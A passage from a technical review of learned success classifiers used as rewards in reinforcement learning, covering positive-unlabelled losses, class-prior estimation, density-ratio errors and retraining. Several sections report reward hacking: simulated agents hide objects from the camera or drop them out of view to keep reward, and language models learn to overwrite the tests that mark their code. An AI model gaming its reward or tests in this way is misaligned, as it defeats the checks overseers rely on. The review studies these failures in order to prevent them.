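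If every state is clearly a success or clearly a failure, an ideal classifier gives the right outputs for any η̂ of at least η_k, because it raises the successes to 1 and leaves the failures at 0. But the non-negative correction weakens this guarantee, because it limits only the average penalty on failures. Suppose that η_k is 0.1, η̂ is 0.5, and the classifier gives successes 0.99. The success examples then subtract more from the penalty than the agent's own successes add, leaving a surplus of 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.84. The classifier could give every failure an output of 0.87, which adds a penalty of 0.9 × 2.04 = 1.84, and the corrected loss would be the same as if it had given them 0. If the prior is too high, the loss may therefore fail to distinguish a good classifier from one that calls almost everything a success.

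Kiryo and colleagues tested priors between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true value. On the handwritten digits, larger errors hurt performance more, and priors that were too low hurt it more than priors that were too high. On the other datasets, a prior 10% or 20% too high was often as good as the true one or better. The researchers suggest that a higher prior strengthens the correction against overfitting. These errors are small compared with those in the training loop, where a prior of 0.5 can be 50 times the true value.

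### Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning

Xu and Denil introduced the non-negative PU loss to reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation usually aims at completing the task, so the classifier should separate successes from failures rather than the expert from the agent. They treat the agent's states as unlabelled data, which makes the PU loss the natural choice. Their method, PURL, uses this loss in two ways.

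In the imitation version, expert demonstrations are the positives, the replay buffer is the unlabelled data, and the reward is −log(1−D). Xu and Denil tested it on three simulated tasks. A two-legged figure had to walk, and a robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack a red cube on a blue one. The classifier saw camera images, while the policy received positions and joint angles, so that any difference in results would come from the reward. A policy trained on the true reward provided the demonstrations, 50 each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking.

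Xu and Denil compared learning curves, averaged over five runs, for four classifiers: plain GAIL, GAIL with heavy data augmentation (random colour changes and cropping of the images), a PU version without the non-negative correction, and the full method. All four came close to the expert at walking. In lifting, plain GAIL overfitted from the start and the policy learned nothing, while the full method came close to the expert and learned much faster than augmented GAIL. In stacking, augmented GAIL began to overfit after 10 million steps. The full method outperformed it by a wide margin but didn't reach the best possible performance.

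They chose the prior η̂ separately for each task and kept it fixed, using 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. For lifting, they also varied η̂ and tested the final classifiers on held-out demonstrations and known failures. The classifier labelled both sets as failures when η̂ was low and as successes when it was high. Only 0.5 classified both sets correctly, and it also produced the best policy. The low-prior result matches the formula, in which every output shrinks in proportion to η̂. The high-prior result is consistent with the weakness of the non-negative loss, which lets failures score highly when η̂ is too large.

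With η̂ at 0.5, the classifier classified more of the agent's states as successes as the policy improved, and by the end this share was close to 0.5. Xu and Denil take this agreement with η̂ as a sign that the classifier works correctly, but it is weak evidence that the prior is right. The ratio r_k averages 1 over the agent's states, so η̂ r_k averages η̂, and capping it at 1 can only lower that average. Even if 90% of the states had been successes, an ideal classifier's average output would have been 0.5.

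The other version of PURL filters the output of a separate reward model, which learns to predict the true reward from a limited set of annotated states. The model's predictions can be far too high in states unlike those. Xu and Denil train a PU classifier with the annotated states as positives and the agent's states as unlabelled data. "Positive" now means that the reward model is reliable, not that the task is solved. The agent receives the predicted reward if the classifier's output is above 0.5, and zero otherwise.

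The baselines were the reward model alone, the lowest prediction from several reward models, the same filter with an ordinary classifier, and a PU filter without the non-negative correction. The annotated states came from policies at different stages of training, from random to expert. In walking, every filter worked well, and both methods without a filter did worse. In lifting, only the full method matched a policy trained on the true reward. In stacking, the full method performed best, while the policy with the ordinary filter started equally well but soon stopped improving and then got worse.

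Without the PU filter, the agent found ways to earn reward while failing the task. The walker held a walking pose without moving. In lifting, the arm dropped the object while its gripper was outside the camera's view, and the predicted reward stayed high. In stacking, the arm hid all the objects from the camera. The filter cut off the reward in each case.

It is less clear that the prior makes the filter work. With η̂ = 0.5, an ideal PU output exceeds 0.5 exactly when r_k is greater than 1, and so does the output of an ideal ordinary classifier with balanced batches. In walking and lifting, where Xu and Denil set the filter's prior to 0.5, ideal versions of both filters should therefore accept the same states. The large difference between them in lifting must come from how real networks behave on limited data. Xu and Denil observe that the ordinary filter overfits to the annotated states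 and suppresses too much reward.

*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) interprets PU losses in imitation learning this way, as a regulariser that may prevent the classifier from overfitting. Among their ideas for future work, Xu and Denil similarly describe the loss as encouraging the classifier to call some proportion of the unlabelled data positive, while the network's own tendencies determine which part. In a final test, they changed the shape of the irrelevant objects on the table between the demonstrations and the agent's environment, so that an ordinary classifier could separate the two sources by those objects alone. Both PU versions did better than their ordinary counterparts, which again suggests less overfitting but is little evidence about whether the outputs are accurate probabilities.

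### A fixed prior on a fixed dataset

ORIL, the method in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, learns only from stored episodes. Its classifier is trained to separate a few demonstrations from a large unlabelled set, and its output becomes the reward for every stored state. The data are fixed, so the class prior is constant and one correct value would be enough. ORIL sets the prior to 0.5 for every task, and its PU loss lacks the non-negative correction. To limit overfitting, it augments the images and trains the reward model on only half of the unlabelled episodes.

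In four simulated tasks with a robot arm, about 25% of the 8,000 stored episodes were successful, which would make 0.5 twice the true share. The paper's other numbers suggest a smaller error. Each successful episode had a 1-in-16 chance of becoming a demonstration, so 2,000 successes should yield about 125 demonstrations, but the tasks had 161 to 298. Those counts imply success rates of about 32% to 60%.

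In an ablation, removing the PU loss from ORIL lowered performance on three of the four tasks. The score is the total reward over 400 steps, with 1 for each solved step. When the arm had to slide a block, ORIL scored 214 with the PU loss and 173 without it, while an agent that received the true rewards scored 312. When it had to stack a banana, ORIL scored 257 with the loss and 232 without it, and the agent with true rewards scored 300. A different regulariser, which stops the classifier from telling demonstrations and other episodes apart by their first ten observations, did about as well as the PU loss on sliding (224) but worse on the banana (178).

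Another experiment kept η̂ at 0.5 but lowered the share of good states by adding episodes from poor policies, which doubled the datasets of four simulated control tasks. ORIL's score hardly changed on one task, rose by 10% on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. Because the datasets also grew, the falls can't be attributed to a wrong prior alone, but ORIL evidently tolerated some change in the mixture with η̂ fixed.

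*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) also sets the prior by hand and finds that results are not sensitive to it. Its first classifier only picks out unlabelled states that are safe to treat as negatives, and another classifier then trains on those. This may explain the insensitivity, because changing η̂ does not change the order of the states as long as few outputs reach 1.

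### Reading the prior off the largest ratio

Tuning η̂ on the PU loss doesn't work. Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* that the loss has a trivial solution, which sets the prior to zero and classifies everything as negative. A programmer can instead choose the η̂ value that produces the best policy, but that requires another way to measure success.

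The data do contain an upper limit on the class prior. Since q_k = η_k p₊ + (1 − η_k) q₋ and densities can't be negative, q_k(s) is at least η_k p₊(s) in every state. Dividing by p₊(s) gives 1/r_k(s) ≥ η_k, and the tightest limit comes from the largest ratio:

η_k ≤ 1/max r_k.

If a clear view of the open drawer is 20 times as common among the examples as among the agent's states, at most 5% of the agent's states are successes.

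The limit equals η_k only if some kind of state occurs among the agent's successes and never among its failures. In general, 1/max r_k equals η_k divided by the largest success probability. If that probability is 80%, the estimate of η_k is 25% too high, and so is every recovered probability.

The data alone can't reveal whether such a region exists. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that one can relabel any part of the successes as failures and get another mixture that fits the same data. To rule this out, statisticians assume *irreducibility*, meaning that the failures don't contain a share of the success distribution.

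The limit also relies on the examples matching the agent's successes. In the shelf example, the largest ratio is 40, so the limit is 1/40, or 0.025, but the true class prior is 0.1. The limit is the largest share of the agent's states that could follow the person's 80:20 mixture, and it is low because the agent rarely uses the high shelf.

### Estimating the prior from the top scores

The largest ratio that a network reports is usually an accident of noise. Garg and colleagues therefore pool all the states above a threshold. Their method, best bin estimation, takes held-out examples and held-out agent states, scores both with the classifier, and divides the share of agent states above the threshold by the share of examples above it. This ratio equals

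η_k + (1 − η_k) × (share of failures above the threshold)/(share of successes above the threshold).

A high threshold excludes more failures but leaves fewer states to count. The method adds a penalty for the uncertainty and chooses the threshold with the lowest total. Suppose there are 500 held-out examples and 5,000 agent states. For 90% confidence, and leaving out a small safety factor, the calculation is:

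| Threshold | Examples above | Agent states above | Ratio | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 (90%) | 900 (18%) | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 300 (60%) | 330 (6.6%) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 5 (1%) | 2 (0.04%) | 0.04 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The method picks a threshold of 0.9 and estimates η̂ = 0.11. If 1% of failures score above 0.9, the true share of successes is 0.095, so the estimate is close. But if the true share were 0.01, the same 1% of failures would raise the estimate to 0.027, nearly three times the true value. The method is therefore least reliable early in training, when a prior that is too high does the most harm. As the agent learns to reach high-scoring states, the share of failures above the threshold may also grow.

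This calculation must use examples the classifier hasn't trained on. A classifier that has memorised its examples scores them highly and everything else low, which pushes the estimate towards zero. When there are only 200 success examples, as in the RCE experiments, setting some aside leaves noticeably fewer for training.

Garg and colleagues alternate between updating the estimate η̂ and training the classifier. In each pass through the data, they discard the fraction η̂ of unlabelled items that look most like positives, train on the rest as negatives, and then re-estimate η̂. On image and text data, this improved both the estimate and the classifier. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses best bin estimation to set the prior when training a model that writes medical reports.

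### When the prior changes

Nakajima and Sugiyama train a model of the density ratio, which doesn't require η̂, and multiply by the prior only when they need a probability. *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (2018) had already used density ratios to handle changing priors, but Nakajima and Sugiyama also estimate the priors, from the lowest value of the same quotient that Garg and colleagues use. When the share of positives changes, they score the new data with the old model, estimate the new prior and move the cut-off between positive and negative, without retraining the model. To estimate the prior, the model only has to rank positives above negatives, but its scale matters for the cut-off and for any probability calculated from the ratio.

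They tested this on four sets of small images with true shares of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, using 500 held-out positives and 5,000 unlabelled images. The estimated share had an average error of 0.01 to 0.05 on three of the sets and up to 0.15 on the fourth, which contained handwritten Japanese characters. An older estimator was off by as much as 0.49. An error of 0.02 is small when the true share is 0.4, but in a training loop with a true share of 0.01, it could make the estimate three times the true value. When they supplied the true share and kept it constant, the non-negative PU method classified more accurately than theirs.

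Their method for changing priors assumes that only the proportions of successes and failures change, while each class keeps looking the same. But an agent's failures change as it learns. For example, the object near the edge of the shelf stays put half the time because of physics. If η_k rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the method multiplies the old odds of success by (0.6/0.4)/(0.1/0.9) = 13.5 and gives a probability of 0.93, although the true value is still 0.5. The assumption can be right for the image in which the gripper hides half of the book, because that image's success probability does rise with the robot's skill. Retraining the ratio model on each round's states avoids the assumption, and the estimate of η_k then refers to the same states as the ratio.

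### Labelling a random sample by hand

The programmer can also draw a random sample of the agent's states and have a person count the successes. If 20 out of 200 are successes, the estimated share is η̂ = 0.10, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval of 0.066 to 0.149. If the true share is at the upper end, this estimate gives a certain success a score of 0.67. If the true share is at the lower end, every state with ρ above 0.66 scores 1. Both errors are small compared with the error from a fixed prior of 0.5, which would be five times too high if the true share were 0.10.

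The success rate is harder to estimate when successes are rare. Two successes in 200 states give an interval from 0.003 to 0.036, whose upper end is thirteen times its lower end. States from the same episode also resemble each other, so 200 states from ten episodes contain much less information than 200 from separate episodes. The sample must come from the pool the classifier trains on, which may be the whole replay buffer and not just the newest episodes.

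A sample of 200 in each of 100 rounds means 20,000 labels, but the programmer can label less often if the prior changes slowly. The labels also help by identifying failures. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that PU learning has a smaller guaranteed error than learning from sorted data when η/√n₊ + 1/√n_u is less than (1−η)/√n₋, where n₊, n_u and n₋ are the numbers of positives, unlabelled states and labelled failures. With 200 positives and 10,000 unlabelled states, matching PU learning takes about 2,800 labelled failures when η is 0.1, but only two when η is 0.9. The result compares upper limits on the error, not actual errors, but it suggests that labelled failures become much more valuable as the agent improves. If something already detects whether an episode succeeded, the program can sort whole episodes without a person.

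Of these ways to set the prior, only a fixed value has been tried inside the reinforcement learning loops described here. Xu and Denil leave a schedule or a running estimate to future work. ORIL's data never change, and Garg and colleagues and Nakajima and Sugiyama tested their estimators on classification datasets, where no agent reacts to the result. In a loop, an estimate based on the classifier's scores would change the reward, which would change the states the agent visits, and those states would affect the next estimate. Counting by hand avoids part of this problem, because a failure with a high score still counts as a failure.

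## Where is the estimated ratio wrong, and how does the agent end up there?

A classifier can learn the density ratio only in the parts of the state space that its training data cover. As the agent seeks reward, it reaches states where the classifier has little or no data, and it returns to those the classifier scores too high.

### Four regions

The success examples cover some states and the agent's data cover others, which divides the state space into four regions. In the drawer task they could look like this:

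| Covered by | Example | True ratio | Effect of training on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples and agent | The drawer is half open, as the robot often leaves it | Positive and finite | Approaches r/(1 + r) |
| Agent only | The drawer is closed | 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| Examples only | The drawer is fully open, which the robot has never managed | No upper limit | Rises towards 1 |
| Neither | The front has come off the drawer and lies on the floor | Undefined (0/0) | None directly |

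States that appear only in the agent's data get a low score, which is correct for failures but wrong for any kind of success that the person left out, such as the middle shelf.

In states that only the examples cover, a higher output always lowers the loss, so the output keeps rising towards 1. How close it gets depends mostly on how long training lasts. When the agent first reaches such a state, the ratio becomes finite but stays very large. If the fully open drawer makes up 30% of the examples and 0.01% of the agent's states, the ratio is 3,000 and the log-odds are 8. A ratio this large is useful because it draws the agent towards successes it has only just discovered.

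In the last region, both densities are zero, so the penalty −p₊(s) log D − q_k(s) log(1 − D) is zero for every D. The loss therefore doesn't constrain the network's output there, which is extrapolated from other states and may be close to 0 or close to 1.

When the classifier is retrained, each state the agent visits moves from the uncovered region into the agent's region. A frozen classifier's regions stop changing when its training ends. If its contrasting states came from a random policy, most of the states a skilled agent later visits lie outside its training data. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that an agent can exploit a classifier trained on a fixed set of failures unless those failures cover the entire state space.

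### When the two collections hardly overlap

The agent's data is finite, so a state that the agent rarely visits may be missing from it. Suppose a view of the open drawer makes up 30% of the examples and its true log-odds are 10, a ratio of about 22,000. The view then makes up 0.0014% of the agent's states, and a random sample of 10,000 states has an 87% chance of not containing it. If the true log-odds were 20, a sample of this size would practically never contain it. When the view is missing from the sample, the classifier receives it only with label 1.

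The classifier's loss on a success example is 0.00005 at log-odds of 10 and 0.000000002 at log-odds of 20, so training barely favours one value over the other. But if the log-odds are the reward, a state at 20 gets twice the reward of a state at 10.

When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate their ratio poorly. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the *density chasm*. Rhodes and colleagues measure the gap in nats by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log r_k(s) over the success examples. In their experiments, estimates were typically good below about 20 nats and often severely wrong above that. A gap of 20 nats corresponds to a typical ratio of 485 million, and they note that high-dimensional data can easily be hundreds of nats apart.

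"Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation" shows that a shortage of data is enough to make the estimated ratio wrong. Its test case uses two bell curves with the same centre, one a millionth as wide as the other. The model has the correct form and only one adjustable parameter, so a simple search finds the best fit. This rules out a bad model or bad optimisation as the cause. With 10,000 samples, the best fit was still far from the true value, and making the sample exponentially larger reduced the error only linearly. The divergence between the two curves works out at about 13 nats, so keeping the divergence below 20 nats does not guarantee a good estimate.

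A success classifier doesn't necessarily face such a large gap. If the examples match the agent's own successes and every state is clearly a success or a failure, the divergence is −log η_k. This is 4.6 nats when one state in a hundred is a success, and reaches 20 only when one in 485 million is. If the divergence is larger than −log η_k, the two collections also differ in some other way. For example, the person who provided the examples may have used a different camera angle or shown a kind of success that the agent rarely achieves.

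An experiment with language models gives some idea of how much a poor estimate of the ratio harms training in practice. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a small model, the student, to answer like GPT-5-Chat, the teacher. A classifier learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and its score is the student's reward. Normally the student first spends one pass through the data copying the teacher's answers, which makes its own answers more like the teacher's. Without this step, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.7 instead of 50.8 on the main test, and 49.7 instead of 50.0 on the others. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to a classifier that could tell the student's answers from the teacher's too easily. The drop is small, so a poor estimate of the ratio can still move the student in roughly the right direction.

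Rhodes and colleagues split the gap into several smaller ones. They create intermediate datasets by mixing samples from the two sources in changing proportions, train one classifier for each neighbouring pair, and multiply the resulting ratios. A ratio of a million might become a product of four ratios of about 32, each of which is easy to estimate. On the two bell curves, this gave almost exactly the right answer from the same 10,000 samples. For the same problem, *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) proposes multinomial logistic regression, in which one model separates several classes. In a training loop, the programmer would have to repeat such a procedure as q_k changes. The procedure would also estimate every difference between the two collections more accurately, including differences unrelated to the task.

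### Errors that more data would not remove

Lighting is one such difference. Xu and Denil warn that a classifier can use it to separate an expert's images from the agent's, and that this becomes more likely as the agent improves. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the person took all the photographs in daylight, while the robot practises around the clock, so that only 10% of its images are bright. Suppose also that the classifier can use just one cue, either the brightness of the image or whether the drawer is open. With balanced batches, its lowest possible losses are:

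| Share of successes η_k | Loss using the drawer | Loss using brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.17 |

Early on, the drawer is the better cue, because almost none of the agent's images show it open. Once more than 10% of them do, brightness separates the sources better. The classifier then outputs 0.91 for a closed drawer in daylight and 0 for an open drawer at night. A network that can use both cues gives a low score to a closed drawer at any hour, but also to an open drawer at night, even though the task is solved.

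The estimated ratio is correct here, because the success examples include no open drawers at night. More daylight photographs would only make the classifier more certain. To change this, the person would have to take some photographs at night.

In other cases the observation doesn't contain the information that decides success. In one of Singh and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to drape a cloth over a box. For comparison, they trained a policy that received only the gripper's position, with a hand-written reward for bringing the gripper close to a target position. The gripper reached the right place but the cloth was not draped over the box, so the failed attempt had the same gripper position as a successful one.

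The same can happen with images. Suppose the robot learns to hold a mug between the camera and the coaster so that the mug seems to stand on it. If the resulting image is identical to one of the person's photographs, no classifier that scores single images can separate them. Retraining doesn't help either, because genuine successes lose as much reward as fakes. For example, if this view makes up 30% of the examples and 60% of the agent's states, and half of those states are genuine and half faked, the ratio is 0.5 for all of them. Only a different observation, such as an image from a second camera, would separate the two.

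### Why the agent finds the overestimates

An estimate that is right on average can still mislead an agent that picks the highest value. Imagine 1,000 regions of the state space that are equally good, and a frozen classifier whose estimate of the log-ratio has an independent, normally distributed error in each, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The region with the highest estimate is then most likely one with a large positive error. On average, the classifier overrates it by 1.6, or a factor of five in the ratio. The overestimate grows with the number of regions the agent can choose from:

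| Regions | Average overestimate of the best-looking one | As a factor in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 11 |

An agent that trains for longer, or that explores more widely, therefore finds larger errors in the same classifier.

Choosing the wrong region does harm only if some regions are better than others. Suppose one region is a success with a true log-ratio of 2, and 1,000 others are failures with a true log-ratio of 0. With the same noise, a failure has the highest estimate in about 24% of cases, even though the success's true ratio is more than seven times as high.

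Errors are also larger where data are scarce. Consider 1,000 equally good regions, where the typical error is 0.5 in 990 of them and 2 in the other ten, which the training data barely cover. The highest estimate falls in one of those ten regions about 90% of the time. The agent therefore tends to end up in the states that the training data cover least.

Underestimates don't have this effect, because the agent avoids states with low scores. Singh and colleagues conclude that exploitation comes from false positives, failures that the classifier scores as successes. An underestimate also tends to last in the training loop, as with the middle shelf, because each visit lowers the score further.

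A low error rate on held-out data is weak evidence that a frozen classifier will stay accurate once an agent trains against it. If the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of the states that a random policy visits, a trained agent may spend nearly all its time in those states. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour automatically, applies this to conformal failure detectors, which come with a statistical guarantee on their errors. The guarantee holds for a fixed policy but weakens when the policy trains against the detector.

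The agent must also be able to reach the error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which a program or another model marks a language model's answers, and argues that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach it. In one experiment, wrong verdicts on up to 40% of the questions only delayed learning or gradually worsened the results, although one model collapsed at 30%. These errors depended on which question the policy received, so it couldn't move towards them. In another experiment, the policy's own behaviour could trigger a systematic error in the judge. Training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88% of the answers that the judge wrongly accepted were empty.

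*Checking the Checkers* also covers models that could overwrite the tests used to mark their code. Two of eight learned to do so by reinforcement learning alone. Another six had first trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which overwrote the tests. Two of those six were doing the same within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed, whereas in the first group it only stopped improving. A few examples were apparently enough for the models to find the error.

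### How fast retraining lowers a wrong score

When the classifier is retrained as the agent collects data, a state the agent exploits is added to that data with label 0. If the state is a failure, the label is correct, so its score should fall. How fast it falls depends on how often the state appears in training batches.

Slow correction is more of a problem in long simulated runs, because exploit states can be a tiny share of a large replay buffer. Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 states and 500 of them show the exploit. A batch with 128 agent states contains 0.64 of them on average, and 53% of batches contain none. Singh and colleagues used batches of 256 and made about ten classifier updates per 1,000 time steps. If half of each batch came from the agent, the classifier would be trained on about six exploit states while the agent took 1,000 further steps, many of which might be exploits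 too. Their robot experiments lasted between 6,200 and 25,000 steps, so the buffer was much smaller. In a buffer of 6,200 states, 500 exploit states would supply about ten images per batch.

The classifier's output takes even longer to fall if the network can hardly distinguish the exploit from a real success. For example, the network might treat the exploit as identical to a view that makes up 30% of the examples. While the exploit makes up 0.5% of the buffer, even an optimal classifier would then estimate a ratio of 60 and output 0.98. The output falls to 0.5 only when the exploit makes up 30% of the buffer. If the buffer starts with 100,000 other states and the agent then does nothing but the exploit, that takes almost 43,000 steps, and the genuine successes lose their high scores at the same rate. A classifier trained only on the newest states would reach this point almost immediately.

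More frequent updates would also speed things up, but researchers disagree on how many are useful. Singh and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 100 updates per 1,000 steps, and 10 worked well for almost every combination of task and method. *CoRe* (2026), which trains a video generator against a learned reward, updates the reward 5 to 10 times for each generator update to keep it calibrated. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) instead begins with one classifier update for every five policy updates. After 200 steps, it updates the classifier only when the average reward −log(1−D) is above 1, which corresponds to a classifier output D of about 0.63. The classifier is then not updated until the policy has started to earn high scores from it. A classifier that is too far ahead of the policy gives every state a score near 0, which leaves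 the agent little to learn from.

### Can the agent return to an old exploit?

Once the score has fallen, the agent goes elsewhere and stops producing examples of the exploit. If the buffer keeps only the newest 100,000 states, the last example disappears 100,000 steps later. Then the exploit is again in neither collection, and the loss no longer keeps its score low. The network's weights may preserve the low score for a while, but any later update can change it as a side effect. Because the exploit resembled a success, updates that raise the scores of real successes are likely to raise its score too. If the agent then finds the exploit again, the correction has to start over.

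A buffer that never deletes anything only slows this down. Once it holds a million states, about one batch in 16 contains any of the 500 exploits.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, studied this problem in the student–teacher method of Chi and colleagues, which normally trains the classifier on only the student's latest answers. They prove that the ideal score in this method is the logarithm of a density ratio, plus a constant for each question, so their results are directly relevant to success classifiers. Their example is a student that has stopped inventing facts and started refusing to answer. The classifier then receives almost no information about invented facts, although the student could easily start inventing them again.

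Ma and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 4,096 earlier comparisons between a student's answer and the teacher's, and drew half of each classifier batch from it. The student still trained only on its new answers. With two students and three automatic judges, the pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. All 24 individual comparisons favoured the pool, though they share questions and so are not independent. In one run, they also counted how often the classifier scored the student's newest answers above the teacher's in more than half of the pairs. This happened six times without the pool and once with it.

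We would expect those six dips if the student kept finding answers that the classifier overrated, but the measurement can't separate changes in the classifier from changes in the student. The average scores also don't show whether any student went back to an old failure. The pool covers only the most recent 16 steps in a phase of 748, so it can't protect against a failure that returns after 100 steps.

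Old data also change the ratio itself, as a replay buffer does. Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer in the same proportions as the two shelves, so the ratios for the two kinds again differ by a factor of 16. If half of the student's data come from a time when it produced both kinds equally often, the factor falls to 7.4. They show that pooling old data with new improves the estimate as long as it removes more noise than it adds error.

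### VICE's comparison of frozen and retrained classifiers

Fu and colleagues compared retraining the classifier with keeping it frozen in three simulated tasks: the maze, the four-legged robot (the ant) and the arm that pushes a cylinder. Both methods received the same success examples. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over five runs, with the spread in brackets. The last column is for an agent that received a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

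| Task | Event wanted | Frozen classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | At every step | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze | At least once | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant | At every step | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant | At least once | 3.93 (1.56) | 0.62 (0.55) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| Pusher | At every step | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
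| Pusher | At least once | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

In the maze, the difference is smaller than the spread between runs, so five runs can't establish it, but in the other two tasks it is large. The ant started three metres from its goal, and with the frozen classifier it barely got closer. In the "at least once" version it ended up further away than it began, assuming the table is also in metres.

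VICE outperformed training on the true success signal in the ant and pusher tasks. A reward of 0 everywhere outside the goal region doesn't indicate which way the agent should go, whereas a classifier's output can rise gradually as the agent approaches the goal. The classifier's output for states between the two collections can therefore be useful even where it estimates the ratio badly.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because VICE differs from the frozen classifier in other ways. Its classifier includes the policy's action probabilities in its formula. It also had access to far more data. The frozen classifier for the ant learned from 1,000 states in all, while VICE collected 10,000 new ones in each of 1,000 rounds. To separate these effects, one could freeze VICE's classifier at the end of training and train a new agent with it.

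The distances also don't show that the agents exploited the frozen classifier. An agent that exploits the classifier fails while earning a high reward, whereas an agent whose reward is flat everywhere fails while earning little. Fu and colleagues report the agents' final distances from the goal but not the classifier's scores for their final states, so either explanation fits.

Their theory has a related gap, which they acknowledge in an appendix. The derivation of VICE assumes the agent's states come from a fixed, uniform distribution, but that distribution changes with the policy. This means, as they put it, that the agent's states are not unbiased negative examples.

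Singh and colleagues found a similar advantage on real robots. With a frozen classifier, the robot failed all ten trials on each of three tasks. With a retrained classifier, it draped the cloth every time and shelved the book in 60% of trials, but never pushed the mug onto the coaster. Retraining alone evidently didn't make up for having only 80 examples per task. When a person also labelled some of the robot's own images, the robot succeeded in every trial on all three tasks.

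### Later comparisons

Chi and colleagues' experiment with language models comes closer to isolating the effect of retraining. In one version, they trained the student to copy the teacher, then froze it and trained the classifier on the student's answers for two passes through the data. They then used the frozen classifier as the reward. In the other version, the classifier continued to train along with the student. Both versions used the same kind of classifier and the same reward. After about 300 steps with the frozen classifier, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers to the main test questions averaged 329. Chi and colleagues did not see this behaviour with the retrained classifier.

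Still, some of their numbers suggest milder drift. The 7-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 345 tokens before training and 414 afterwards, moving away from the teacher's length. Chi and colleagues also chose which saved version of each student to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length. The reported averages don't rule out a small, lasting overestimate of long answers, though the longer answers could also be better ones.

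In the video experiments in *CoRe*, the gap between the scores of generated and real videos grew with a fixed reward and stayed near zero with a retrained one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier that can't tell the videos apart also produces a gap of zero. *CoRe* cautions that a generated video can match the score of a real one without matching its quality, and adds a training term that compares the videos' features directly.

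Freezing the reward model sometimes works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested frozen reward models in several small environments where the agent could earn reward by cheating. Freezing was enough in environments where the model had already learned the true reward, but in the others the agent exploited the model and true performance collapsed. A reward model that kept learning would have been worse in this setting, because its training data included the reward earned by cheating. Retraining therefore helps only if the new labels are correct for the exploited states. A success classifier's label of 0 is correct for the agent's failures but wrong for its successes.

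Evidence that robot policies exploit success detectors is only beginning to appear. *No Free Checker* calls the question of how far a policy can be optimised against a learned judge "largely undeveloped" in robotics, and notes that claims of robustness come from each reward model's own developers. *CriticHack* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning robot policies against two existing reward models that score camera images. On one task, opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, the policy trained with the reward model Robometer succeeded more often as training went on, but it also acted on the wrong object more often. When the same policy was trained on the simulator's own success signal, only the successes increased. The pattern appeared in independent runs and again on a physical robot, although the reward models still separated successes from failures overall.

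A retrained success classifier should do better on this error. If all the examples show the middle drawer open, an image with just the top drawer open appears only in the agent's data, and its score should fall as the robot repeats the mistake. But the scores of the robot's correct attempts also fall, and the classifier has to learn the difference between the drawers from the examples the person supplied at the start.

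## Which countermeasures work, and what does each one cost?

Retraining the classifier and correcting its loss for unlabelled data both reuse information the training loop already has. The most effective measures so far add new information, which somebody has to supply by answering questions while the robot practises or by recording whether each attempt succeeded. Measures that only limit the classifier, or replace it with a model trained elsewhere, need no new labels but solve less of the problem.

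### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

Singh and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ). At fixed intervals, the program picks the state with the highest predicted success among those the robot has visited since the last query. A person then says whether the image of that state shows the solved task.

A more common rule is to ask about the state the classifier is least certain about, the one with an output nearest 0.5. Singh and colleagues report that this rule didn't work very well, though they give no figures. They explain that the classifier has to avoid false positives, which the agent exploits, but doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. Only a high-scoring state can be a false positive. Suppose a drawer with its front torn off scores 0.98 and a blurred view of a closed drawer scores 0.5. The uncertainty rule selects the blurred view,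 and the agent keeps earning reward from the broken drawer. They add that failures are much easier to find than successes, so questions about probable successes are less likely to be wasted.

Another reason is that an agent using the uncertainty rule would ask about obvious successes. When nine in ten of the agent's states are successes, the formula for a retrained classifier's output gives only 0.526 for a certain success. The class prior shifts all log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't change which state scores highest.

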